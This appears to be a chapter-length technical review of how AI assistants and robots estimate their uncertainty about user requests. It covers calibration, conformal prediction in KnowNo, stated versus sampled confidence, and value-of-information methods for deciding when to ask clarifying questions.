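Sixteen people read 13 sentences and clicked on a goal after each of 40 phrases. The model accounted for 69% of the variation in their average choices, while GPT-3.5 accounted for none. By the end of each sentence, both the model and the people had identified the right goal, with an average probability of 0.89 for the model and 0.79 for the people. But Martinsons and colleagues generated the sentences with the model itself, so the exact kind and rate of noise were already built into it. People had to infer these, as would a system used by real typists.

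### Agreeing with people is not calibration

CLIPS's probabilities for the gems had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average judgments, compared with 0.85 for a typical participant. That is impressive for a model of how people understand requests. But an assistant deciding whether to open a door needs calibrated probabilities, and correlation with human judgments doesn't measure calibration.

Correlation with people's judgments can't show that a model is calibrated, because correlation ignores scale. If a model moved every one of people's probabilities halfway towards 25%, it would correlate with them perfectly but be far less sure than they were. People also aren't the standard to match, since they gave the true goal less probability than CLIPS did on these puzzles.

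The 0.74 for the true goal doesn't measure calibration either, because overconfidence can raise it. Suppose one of two goals is right 80% of the time. A calibrated system assigns them 80% and 20%, so it gives the true goal 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. A system that always assigns 100% to the more likely goal averages 0.80.

The Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, would rank these two correctly. Ying and colleagues reported it in 2023 for 20 maze scenes and 120 people. Lower scores are better, and an even guess scores 0.19 when averaged over the four gems. With the instruction but before any movement, their model scored 0.09 and people scored 0.10. This is good evidence that the instruction helped, but 20 scenes composed by researchers can't establish calibration.

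The prior is another obstacle to calibration. CLIPS starts by treating every goal as equally likely, which suits puzzles but not households. A family of four sets four places on most nights, so an assistant that starts with equal probabilities for one, two, three and four places will be too uncertain about how many the family wants and will overestimate the chance that it wants only one. A prior based on past dinners would be better.

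CLIPS also needs a complete list of goals, four in the maze and six to twelve in the household. If the person wants something that isn't on the list, the probabilities of the listed goals still add up to one, so the assistant may become very confident in a wrong goal. Listing every goal soon becomes impossible outside a game, and so does listing every command that a request might express. The researchers also chose by hand which actions count as salient.

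CLIPS also cannot ask which gem the person wants, though the answer would settle many of the puzzles immediately. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, 2026) adds clarifying questions and uses a language model to propose the possible intentions.

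## Robots and language models that must know when they are unsure

CLIPS, the maze assistant, needs someone to build a list of goals and a planner for its small world. A language model can instead propose actions for almost any request and assign each a probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses both abilities in KnowNo, a system that decides whether a robot should carry out a command or ask a person for help.

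Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model receives the command and a list of the objects in view, and writes four possible actions, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here". It then gives the model the five options as a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability the model assigns to each letter. Scoring single letters avoids penalising longer descriptions.

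KnowNo discards every option below a cutoff. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

If the model's probabilities were calibrated, a designer could work out the cutoff by weighing the harm of a mistake against the bother of a question, as Horvitz did for LookOut. Ren and colleagues assume they are not, so they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the cutoff from the model's record on commands with known answers.

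### Setting the cutoff

Take nine commands for which the designer knows the intended action. For each one, record the probability that the model gave to the right option, and sort the nine scores:

0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.47, 0.30, 0.08

Suppose the designer wants the right option to survive the cutoff 80% of the time. With N examples and a permitted error rate of ε, the cutoff is the score in this position, counting from the top:

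k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number

Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.30, so the robot keeps only options with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.52 and the metal bowl 0.36, the robot keeps both and asks. If someone asks for the plastic bowl by name and the model gives it 0.90, the robot keeps only that option and acts. If no option reaches 0.30, the robot also asks.

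If the new command comes from the same source as the nine examples, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of the ten gaps around their scores, from above 0.97, to between 0.97 and 0.93, and so on down to below 0.08. Eight of those gaps are above the cutoff of 0.30, so the right option is kept with a probability of 80%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model often gives the right option a low score, which lowers the cutoff, lets more options through and makes the robot ask more often.

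With nine examples, the cutoff depends heavily on which examples are drawn. The 80% is an average over possible draws, and about one such cutoff in 14 would keep the right option less than 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for one-step tasks. They also set the cutoff more strictly than the formula requires, so that 99% of calibration sets would produce a cutoff that meets the target. For a target of 85%, this means aiming for about 89%.

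Tasks with several steps need one more change, because what the robot does first affects what it sees next. Ren and colleagues score each example by the lowest probability given to the right option at any step. The resulting cutoff applies to the whole task, so the target applies to getting every step right.

### Success and help rates

In one trial, a mobile robot picked up objects from an office kitchen counter and put them in a drawer or the right bin. In another, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes, but the model had been told only some of those tastes. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that treats the model's probabilities as accurate. The rule adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a target. The researchers adjusted that target so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

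| Trial | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Face value | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Food sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Face value | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both trials and asked fewer questions than the simpler rule. In the kitchen trial, it still asked 67 questions per 100 commands. This produced 25 more correct plans than never asking, or about one extra correct plan for every 2.7 questions. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, but real robots drop things, so some correct plans did not lead to completed tasks.

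These results are for PaLM-2L, a Google model. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help on 86% of commands.

### What an 85% target covers

The guarantee holds only on average, over commands like those used to set the cutoff. If one command in ten is a permanent deletion, an assistant with an 85% target could get every deletion wrong and still meet the target. The guarantee also no longer holds if the kinds of commands change. Ren and colleagues generated their scenarios at random, including what the person wanted, so their cutoffs fit those scenarios, and a household with other habits would need new examples to set its own cutoff.

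The 85% success target applies to all commands together, not separately to those the robot carries out without asking. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose a wrong plan for 13 commands in 100 and acted without asking on 33. If all 13 errors were among those 33, the robot was wrong 39% of the time when it acted alone. The true figure may be much lower, because some errors probably came from questions whose options didn't include the right one, but even a 39% error rate on those commands is compatible with a guarantee of 85% overall.

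Conformal prediction doesn't correct the individual probabilities either, so an option that the model scores at 0.90 may not have a 90% chance of being right. Squaring every score would change the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.09 but leave the same options in every set, so the sets don't show whether the scores are accurate probabilities. An assistant needs the actual probability that an option is right to weigh the risk of a wrong deletion against the inconvenience of asking a question.

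The method also treats every error as equally bad, so choosing the wrong plastic bowl counts as much toward the permitted 15% as putting the metal one in the microwave. A designer could set a separate, stricter cutoff for dangerous commands, but stricter targets require more labelled examples. With 400 examples, the formula works only for targets up to about 99.75%. Beyond that, k exceeds 400, the cutoff drops to zero, and the robot always asks. It would take 9,999 labelled deletions to reach the 99.99% that a permanent deletion required in the earlier backup example.

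Finally, a robot can meet its target without asking about the right commands. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ in one detail, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there are several. They first repeated KnowNo's kitchen test with GPT-3.5 and got similar results, with 79% success and questions on 80% of tasks. On the new pairs, KnowNo kept more options for the vague task than for its clear twin in only 16% of cases with GPT-4 and 40% with Llama 3 8B. (Ivanova and colleagues write that KnowNo stayed below 10%, but their own table lists these higher figures.)

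The researchers classed 42% of the vague tasks as matters of preference, where the robot should ask, and most of the rest as common sense, where it usually shouldn't. But the methods they tested tended to ask either almost always or almost never, whatever the type of task. The models they used are old, and often gave one option so much probability that no others remained.

### Three kinds of confidence

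KnowNo uses token probabilities, as the calendar assistant's parser did. A developer can also prompt the model for its confidence in words or numbers, or sample several answers and count how many agree. For the command "delete backup-2", a model might assign the token for "backup-2" a probability of 0.97, give a confidence of 85% when prompted, and output backup-2 in nine of ten samples.

If a model answers immediately, sampling is mostly a slow way to estimate its token probabilities. If it reasons first, how often it gives an answer across samples can differ widely from that answer's token probability in any one sample. Its reasoning may lead to backup-2 in one sample and backup-3 in the next, and each time the token probability for the chosen answer may be close to 1. In that case, the model's uncertainty shows only in the disagreement between samples.

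Developers often have little choice but to rely on a model's stated confidence, because many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities and repeated sampling is expensive for an agent that takes dozens of steps. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of stated confidence. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

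Token probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. For stated confidence, the figure was 51% to 68%, where 50% is chance. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct. When models rated their confidence with verbal labels, this was true in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Kumaran found the same pattern for stated confidence in four reasoning models. If it holds for commands, an assistant's claim to be 95% sure mainly indicates that it intends to go ahead.

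Stated confidence is sometimes the better signal, though. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents try to solve small mazes together. Each agent saw half of the maze, and they took turns sending each other probabilities for the next move. With GPT-4.1-mini, probabilities estimated from ten samples were better calibrated than stated ones and led to more solved mazes. With GPT-5.4-nano, the stated probabilities were better calibrated because the samples tended to agree even when they were wrong. Sampling also brought no clear gain in solved mazes for that model. The researchers suggest that heavier training on human preferences may have made the newer model's samples too uniform.

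This comparison shows that a developer who switches models can't assume the old choice of signal is still right. It covers only two small models on 30 mazes, which is too little to establish which signal suits which kind of model.

Shi and colleagues also trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the models' stated probabilities. With this correction, the average success rate after four rounds of messages at least doubled for all four models tested. But the right move in these mazes was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the network. Much of the network's correction for that model therefore came from learning the prior, meaning which moves are usually right. Learning what users usually want would help a command assistant too, as long as their habits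 stayed the same.

Training the model itself can also help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that reduced expected calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. The confidence measure used here combines the model's stated confidence with agreement between samples. After training, the error was still nearly twice as large on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones.

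Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but become less so when trained to follow instructions and please human raters. They found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had included some in its GPT-4 report.

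### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

An agent may be unsure because a task is hard or because the request is vague, and a single confidence score doesn't distinguish between them. If a shopper asks for "a black leather wallet under $40" and the shop has hundreds of wallets, the agent should keep looking, but if the shopper only asks for "a wallet", it may be better to ask what kind.

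Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, changed the prompt so that at every step the agent reports its confidence in its next action and, separately, its doubt about the request. A doubt score of 0 means that the request settles everything, 0.5 that it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 that critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent has to ask for clarification.

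To test this, Matsnev took 100 tasks from an online shop and 100 from a simulated household and made half of each set vague. He removed details such as colour and material from shopping requests, and the object or the destination from household ones, leaving requests like "put a mug somewhere". The table shows F1, which combines the share of questions that concerned vague requests (precision) with the share of vague requests that prompted a question (recall). The comparison agents report one confidence score and can see their earlier scores. The last row, which isn't from the paper, gives the score of an agent that asks every time, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

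| Model | Shop: one score | Shop: two scores | Household: one score | Household: two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separately reporting doubt about the request helped in nine of the ten comparisons, sometimes a great deal. But in the shop, only GLM-4.7 did better than an agent that always asks, and in the household, only DeepSeek and GPT-OSS clearly did.

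F1 slightly underrates models that ask few but well-targeted questions. In the household, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were about vague requests, although it asked about only 48% of those requests. That could be a good policy if questions are annoying and wrong guesses do little harm. Its result in the shop is harder to defend, since it asked about only around one vague request in ten, and most of its few questions were about complete requests.

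The scores were also poor as probabilities. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in its actions on every benchmark and with every prompt, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. Matsnev didn't test the calibration of the scores for doubt about the request, and couldn't have done so directly, because 0.5 on that scale means "one choice is open", not "a 50% chance of guessing wrong". An assistant can use such a score to decide when to ask a question, but can't multiply it by the harm a mistake would do to get the expected harm.

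Asking for extra scores may also have made the agents slightly worse at their tasks. Average success over all models and benchmarks was 28.6% when agents gave a single score and didn't see it again, 27.8% when they did see it again, and 27.0% when the second score was added. Matsnev attributes the decline to agents using their reasoning to consider whether the request was vague. GPT-5.1 had a larger drop on a set of simulated websites, from 32% to 19%.

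### Confidence over a long task

Even perfect calibration at each step doesn't determine how likely an agent is to finish a task correctly. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per task, states 95% confidence at each, and is right at 95% of them. If no task contains more than one error, half the tasks contain one and the other half succeed. If the errors are independent, 60% succeed. If they all fall in the same 5% of tasks, 95% succeed. A misread request tends to cluster errors this way, because an agent that has picked the wrong backup will go on to check, compress and delete it.

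*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration at several points along tasks of up to 50 steps. Across four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

Matsnev similarly found that, in the household tasks, the number of steps distinguished successes from failures better than GPT-5.1's confidence scores did. Given one success and one failure, the confidence scores, multiplied across all steps, ranked the pair correctly 90% to 96% of the time. Dividing one by the number of steps gave the correct ranking 96% to 99% of the time, because failing agents wandered about for longer. The step count is little use to an assistant that has to decide at the first step whether it has understood the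 request.

### Probabilities about what a user meant

Most of this evidence concerns questions with a fixed answer. On such questions, a model should assign the right answer a higher probability as it gets more information, reaching 100% with complete information. When a request is ambiguous, even an ideal model should remain uncertain, giving each reading a probability that matches how often people mean it. Good calibration on facts doesn't show that a model can estimate those frequencies.

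Direct tests of probabilities over users' intentions are scarce, and most of the nearest work measures something else:

- *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (2024) attaches confidence scores to details that a user has given in conversation, such as Cambridge as the place of departure. The doubt there is mostly about whether the model has extracted the detail correctly.
- *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asks models how likely a described traveller is to choose each of several destinations. It checks whether the answers are stable when the question is repeated or reworded, and not whether travellers choose that way.
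- *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests whether a model can identify a person's hidden goals by asking questions, without scoring the probabilities it held along the way.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether language models update probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. Without written reasoning, the models updated incorrectly, and acting on their updates reduced success by at least 30% compared with acting on exact ones. A model's answers in separate conversations could also be inconsistent enough for someone to construct a set of bets that the model was certain to lose. Written reasoning narrowed the gap in success considerably.

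A model also has to generate an interpretation before it can assign it a probability. In another test by Xu and colleagues, with 120 ambiguous database questions, models produced all the interpretations only 12% to 28% of the time, even when they could answer each one separately.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from robotics. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, had a model list a user's possible intentions, give each a probability, and then judge how well each available action would serve each intention. The probability of action y given instruction u is the sum over intentions θ:

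P(y | u) = Σ P(y | θ) × P(θ | u)

One instruction was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". Suppose all the robot's candidate actions use the right-hand hole. A model that only picks the best action chooses that hole with great confidence, but one that first accounts for who might be speaking, and assigns a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, has to put that 10% on "none of the above".

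Yuan and colleagues then applied conformal prediction with a target of 85%, using 80 instructions for calibration and 40 for testing. Listing intentions gave the best balance between keeping the right options and avoiding needless questions. When the model reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, it classified nearly every instruction as ambiguous, so the robot asked almost every time. With the new method and the chance to ask, the robot succeeded 15 percentage points more often on ambiguous instructions than an earlier system that never asked, a difference of three successes in 20 trials.

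This still doesn't test whether the 10% is right. For an ambiguous instruction, the researchers counted both holes as correct and wanted the robot to keep both, so a model that gave left-handed users 50% could have done just as well. Checking the number would require many real users who each had one hole in mind. An assistant could gather such evidence from its users' answers to its questions. But if it asked only when it was unsure, it wouldn't learn how often it is wrong when it is confident, so it would sometimes have to ask then too.

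## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

Someone asks a kitchen robot for a coffee with milk. The robot has cow's milk and oat milk, and estimates a 30% chance that this person avoids dairy. Whether it should ask depends on more than that probability. If most people who drink dairy are also content with oat milk, the robot can pour oat milk without asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) to make this kind of comparison for requests in ordinary language. The value of information is the expected gain from learning an answer before acting. LookOut's thresholds were based on the same idea, but it considered only one yes-or-no question. In REVOIR, a language model writes the possible intentions, possible questions and likely replies.

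### Two intentions and one question

Suppose the drinks have these values to the two kinds of person:

| | Drinks dairy (70%) | Avoids dairy (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's milk | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Oat milk | 0.8 | 1 | 0.86 |

If the robot can't ask, it should pour oat milk, which has an expected value of 0.86, even though the person probably drinks dairy. If it asks "Do you avoid dairy?" and gets a true answer, it can always pour the right milk, which is worth 1. The answer is worth the difference, 1 − 0.86 = 0.14, so the robot should ask if the question costs less than that.

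In general, let b be a set of possible intentions with weights wᵢ, and let G(a, i) be how well action a serves intention i. C stands for costs to the user, such as reading a question and writing a reply. The value of acting now is

R(b) = max over actions a of [Σ wᵢ × G(a, i) − C(a)]

and the value of asking is

V_ask = max over questions q of [Σ wᵢ × R(bᵢ) − C(q)]

where bᵢ is the updated set after the reply that someone with intention i would give. REVOIR asks if V_ask is higher than the value of acting.

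One of the paper's two tests uses ambiguous factual questions, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. There, each turn goes as follows:

1. The model writes five different intentions the user might have.
2. It scores each from 0 to 10 for consistency with what the user has said. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights.
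3. It writes five possible questions. For each one, it plays a user with each intention in turn and writes that user's reply, which makes 25 replies.
4. After each reply, it rescores the intentions, drafts an answer and rates that answer against them.
5. REVOIR compares the best question, less its cost, with answering now.

This calculation includes only the next question, so it can be wrong when one answer isn't enough. Suppose a user wants one of four equally likely backups deleted. Deleting the right one is worth 1, deleting a wrong one is worth −9, and doing nothing is worth 0. One yes-or-no question leaves two candidates, and guessing between them is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4, so the assistant would still do nothing. The calculation therefore gives the first question no value, even though a second would identify the right backup. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate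 has this limitation.

### Letting the user object afterwards

Sometimes an assistant can act first and let the user correct it. REVOIR then adds the expected value of a second attempt to the value of acting and subtracts a penalty for the correction.

Suppose the robot pours cow's milk, and anyone who avoids dairy sends it back and gets oat milk. If sending it back reduces the value of the outcome by k, pouring cow's milk has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − k). Asking first reduces the value by 0.1 for everyone, leaving 0.90. Pouring without asking is therefore better if k is below a third, because only 30% of people have to send the milk back.

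This depends on users noticing the mistake. If half the people who avoid dairy drink the coffee without realising, pouring cow's milk is worth at most 0.85, and the robot should ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with human volunteers and found some evidence that people do miss such mistakes. The two agreed on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, but the volunteers would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. In six such cases, the answer looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

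### Informative answers that change nothing

Many systems instead choose questions to reduce uncertainty. They usually measure uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The expected drop in entropy from asking a question is its information gain, which is 0.88 bits for "Do you avoid dairy?" If the cow's milk has run out, the answer is worth nothing because the robot will pour oat milk whatever the person says, but the information gain is still 0.88 bits.

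Entropy also doesn't account for the stakes. If there is a 4.7% chance that a user who typed "delete backup-2" meant backup-3, asking which backup they meant yields about 0.27 bits, whether or not the deletion can be undone. But with the losses assumed earlier for that example, asking instead of guessing prevents an expected loss of 0.047 if the user can undo the deletion and 47 if it is permanent. A system that asks until its entropy falls below a fixed level treats the two cases alike.

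Information gain is still a sensible target for many tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that it is the special case of their rule in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right intention. If every wrong guess is equally useless, as when each reading of a database question needs its own query, the two rules will often select the same questions. With information gain, the designer also doesn't have to estimate how bad each mistake would be, which may be the least certain number in the calculation.

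Two training methods from 2026 meet part of the objection, because they reward progress towards a known right answer and not certainty as such. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained small models with a method called CIGAsk, which scores each question by

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

The probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. A reply that leaves the right answer unchanged, like the one about dairy when only oat milk is left, should score about zero. In one example, a financial table listed an operating loss for both 2018 and 2019, and the user asked for the amount without specifying the year. A model without this training responded with a request for "more context", which produced no new information, and then gave a wrong figure. The trained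 model gave the right figure after its question about which period the user meant.

This score grades only the questions the model asks, so a second reward adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 for asking about a clear one or not asking about an ambiguous one. Without the second reward, a 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on roughly 17% of the ambiguous financial requests. With both rewards, it did so on roughly 87% of them, but also on roughly 26% of the clear ones. Because only about 16% of the requests in the dataset are ambiguous, roughly three in five of the model's questions were about clear requests. The same training worked far better on another base model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on roughly 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones.

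Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to monitor an agent's tool calls in simulated shop and airline systems and ask the user questions. The model's reward is the increase in the log probability of the user's true goal after the exchange. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question that only adds clutter can earn less than zero. Across five different agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. When a larger model without the training took the same role, it asked 2.6 questions per task and success fell to 23.0%.

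When Deng and colleagues allowed more questions, success peaked at a moderate number and then levelled off or fell. They attribute the decline to distraction. Language models don't reliably ignore text in front of them, so an answer can leave them worse off even when there is no penalty for asking. In theory, that can't happen to a rational agent, because it can ignore the answer.

Both methods need a known right answer during training, but the finished models don't have to simulate 25 replies before each question. Neither reward accounts for how serious a mistake would be, so a question that prevents a harmless error can earn as much as one that prevents a permanent deletion.

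### Breakfasts and film trivia

The other test of REVOIR is ADAPT, a simulated household where an assistant makes breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. ADAPT has 16 invented users and eight tasks. REVOIR asks all its questions before it starts cooking. The table shows the share of preferences each assistant satisfied. All the assistants used Llama 3.1 70B.

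| Assistant | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct (alternates written reasoning with actions) | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| Trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 to 9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with example users | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0 to 2.1 |
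| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR beat the trained assistant by 13 to 15 points and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 56.0% result better indicates how it would do with a stranger, because for familiar users the examples in its prompt included that user's true preferences.

The rule for choosing questions explains only part of this. A good list of hypotheses seems to matter at least as much. These figures come from a version that gives each of 16 possible preferences its own probability. Another version used the same rule but weighed six complete profiles against one another. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct with about as many questions.

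REVOIR may also have stopped asking too early. The test deducted only 0.0005 per question, so REVOIR should have kept asking whenever it expected to gain more than 0.05 percentage points. It stopped after about two questions, well short of the 65.5% possible with full knowledge. But the assistant that always asks reached only about 52% after 22 questions, so further questions may have been hard to use.

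On the factual questions, the gains came mostly from reduced effort. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, answers scored 0.49 out of 1 when the model asked no questions and 0.62 when it could see the right answer. REVOIR scored 0.54 to 0.55. A variant that pursued information gain scored 0.52 to 0.54 and asked up to nine questions. The next table shows results when users could correct a wrong answer. The word allowance is how long a message can be before REVOIR penalizes it.

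| Method | Questions if the answer is final | Questions if users can correct it | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word allowance | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| REVOIR, largest word allowance | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 |
| Information gain, smallest word allowance | 1.96 | 2.24 | 1.39 |
| Information gain, largest word allowance | 9.06 | 8.53 | 1.67 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when users could correct it, and no other method adapted nearly as much. The total burden on the user, counting both questions and corrections, fell from 5.57 to 3.85 messages with the largest allowance but rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24, with the smallest.

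More reasoning did not have this effect when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only unevenly. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models, and suggest that the extra reasoning goes into polishing the answer rather than considering whether to ask.

Some questions don't need clarifying, because one answer can cover every reading. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question directly, it listed the actors from four versions. A list like this works whichever film the user meant, just as the red door in the CLIPS puzzle led to both gems. With some reasoning, such direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the marking didn't penalise length. But some actions, such as deleting a backup, can't suit both readings.

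### What a question costs

In January 2026, eight months before REVOIR, *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues) applied the same rule to four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping from vague requests. A language model gave a probability for each possibility and predicted the user's replies to multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the rule led to more questions about diseases even though the penalty per question was the same.

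The researchers compared it with simpler policies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold, and tuned each of these separately for every price. Over 20 combinations of task, model and price, the rule matched or beat the best of them in 18. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games, the scores were:

| Cost per question | Best tuned policy | Value of information | Difference |
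|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The lead of 1.36 points is impressive for a method that needs no tuning. But when the penalty for asking was highest, the best policy was never to ask, and the rule still asked questions and scored below zero. It must have overestimated the value of its questions, because with accurate estimates it would have done at least as well, on average, as never asking.

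One likely reason is that the rule picks the question with the highest estimated value, which is often the one whose value is most overestimated. Suppose five questions are all worthless, and the errors in their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.06 on average, enough to justify asking that question at a cost of 0.05. REVOIR can make the same error on factual questions, because it compares the best of five questions with a single draft answer.

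Both papers also assume that someone can say how large the penalty for asking a question should be. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. On factual questions, REVOIR bases the penalty on length, so a message within the length allowance incurs none, however many came before it. But a real user may not mind the first question and still find the fifth infuriating.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, left out the number and described the user to the agent instead. They created 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three agent benchmarks by deleting details from the instructions. Trial runs showed which gaps made agents fail every time and which ones agents could fill by themselves. The agent could ask a simulated user who knew the missing details.

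In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 100 of these tasks three times under each of four conditions. Without asking any questions, it passed 39.3% of the tasks' checkpoints. The last column shows the gain per additional question compared with the row above or, for the first row, compared with asking nothing.

| What the agent read about the user | Questions | Gain in checkpoints passed | Points per extra question |
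|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.11 |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.01 |
| Waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.07 |

The agent clearly responded to the descriptions and concentrated its questions on the tasks that needed them. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the gap was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the user was busy. Neighbouring rows differ so little that chance may explain the dip in the third. Still, the questions beyond the first 186 helped little, and a user whose time is valuable would not want them.

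The descriptions combine how much of a burden a question is with orders about when to ask, such as "Do not guess", so the experiment partly measures how well models follow orders. Pu and colleagues did not measure how much of a burden interruptions are to people. They also found large differences between models that were given no such description. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs on tool-use tasks and 81% on coding tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% and none.

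### Estimates that all come from language models

In REVOIR, a language model generates the hypotheses about what the user meant, their weights, the simulated replies and the estimated rewards. In the breakfast test, the same Llama model also played the real user. If the hypotheses leave out what the user meant, none of the simulated users will have that intention, and the estimated benefit of asking about it will be too low to justify the question.

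The weights are a particular weakness. A program could read them from the model's log probabilities, which would be closest to the channel model in Bayes' rule, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that typos and text length often affect these probabilities. A typo that is equally unlikely under every hypothesis cancels out, but longer descriptions of an intention tend to get less probability, just as longer programs did. So the researchers had the model give scores from 0 to 10 instead.

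Those scores measure how consistent an intention is with the conversation, not how common it is. A rare meaning and a common one that fit the words equally well should get equal weight, unless plausibility also affects the model's scores. The prior then affects the result mainly through which hypotheses the model lists. That may be why example users helped so much with breakfast.

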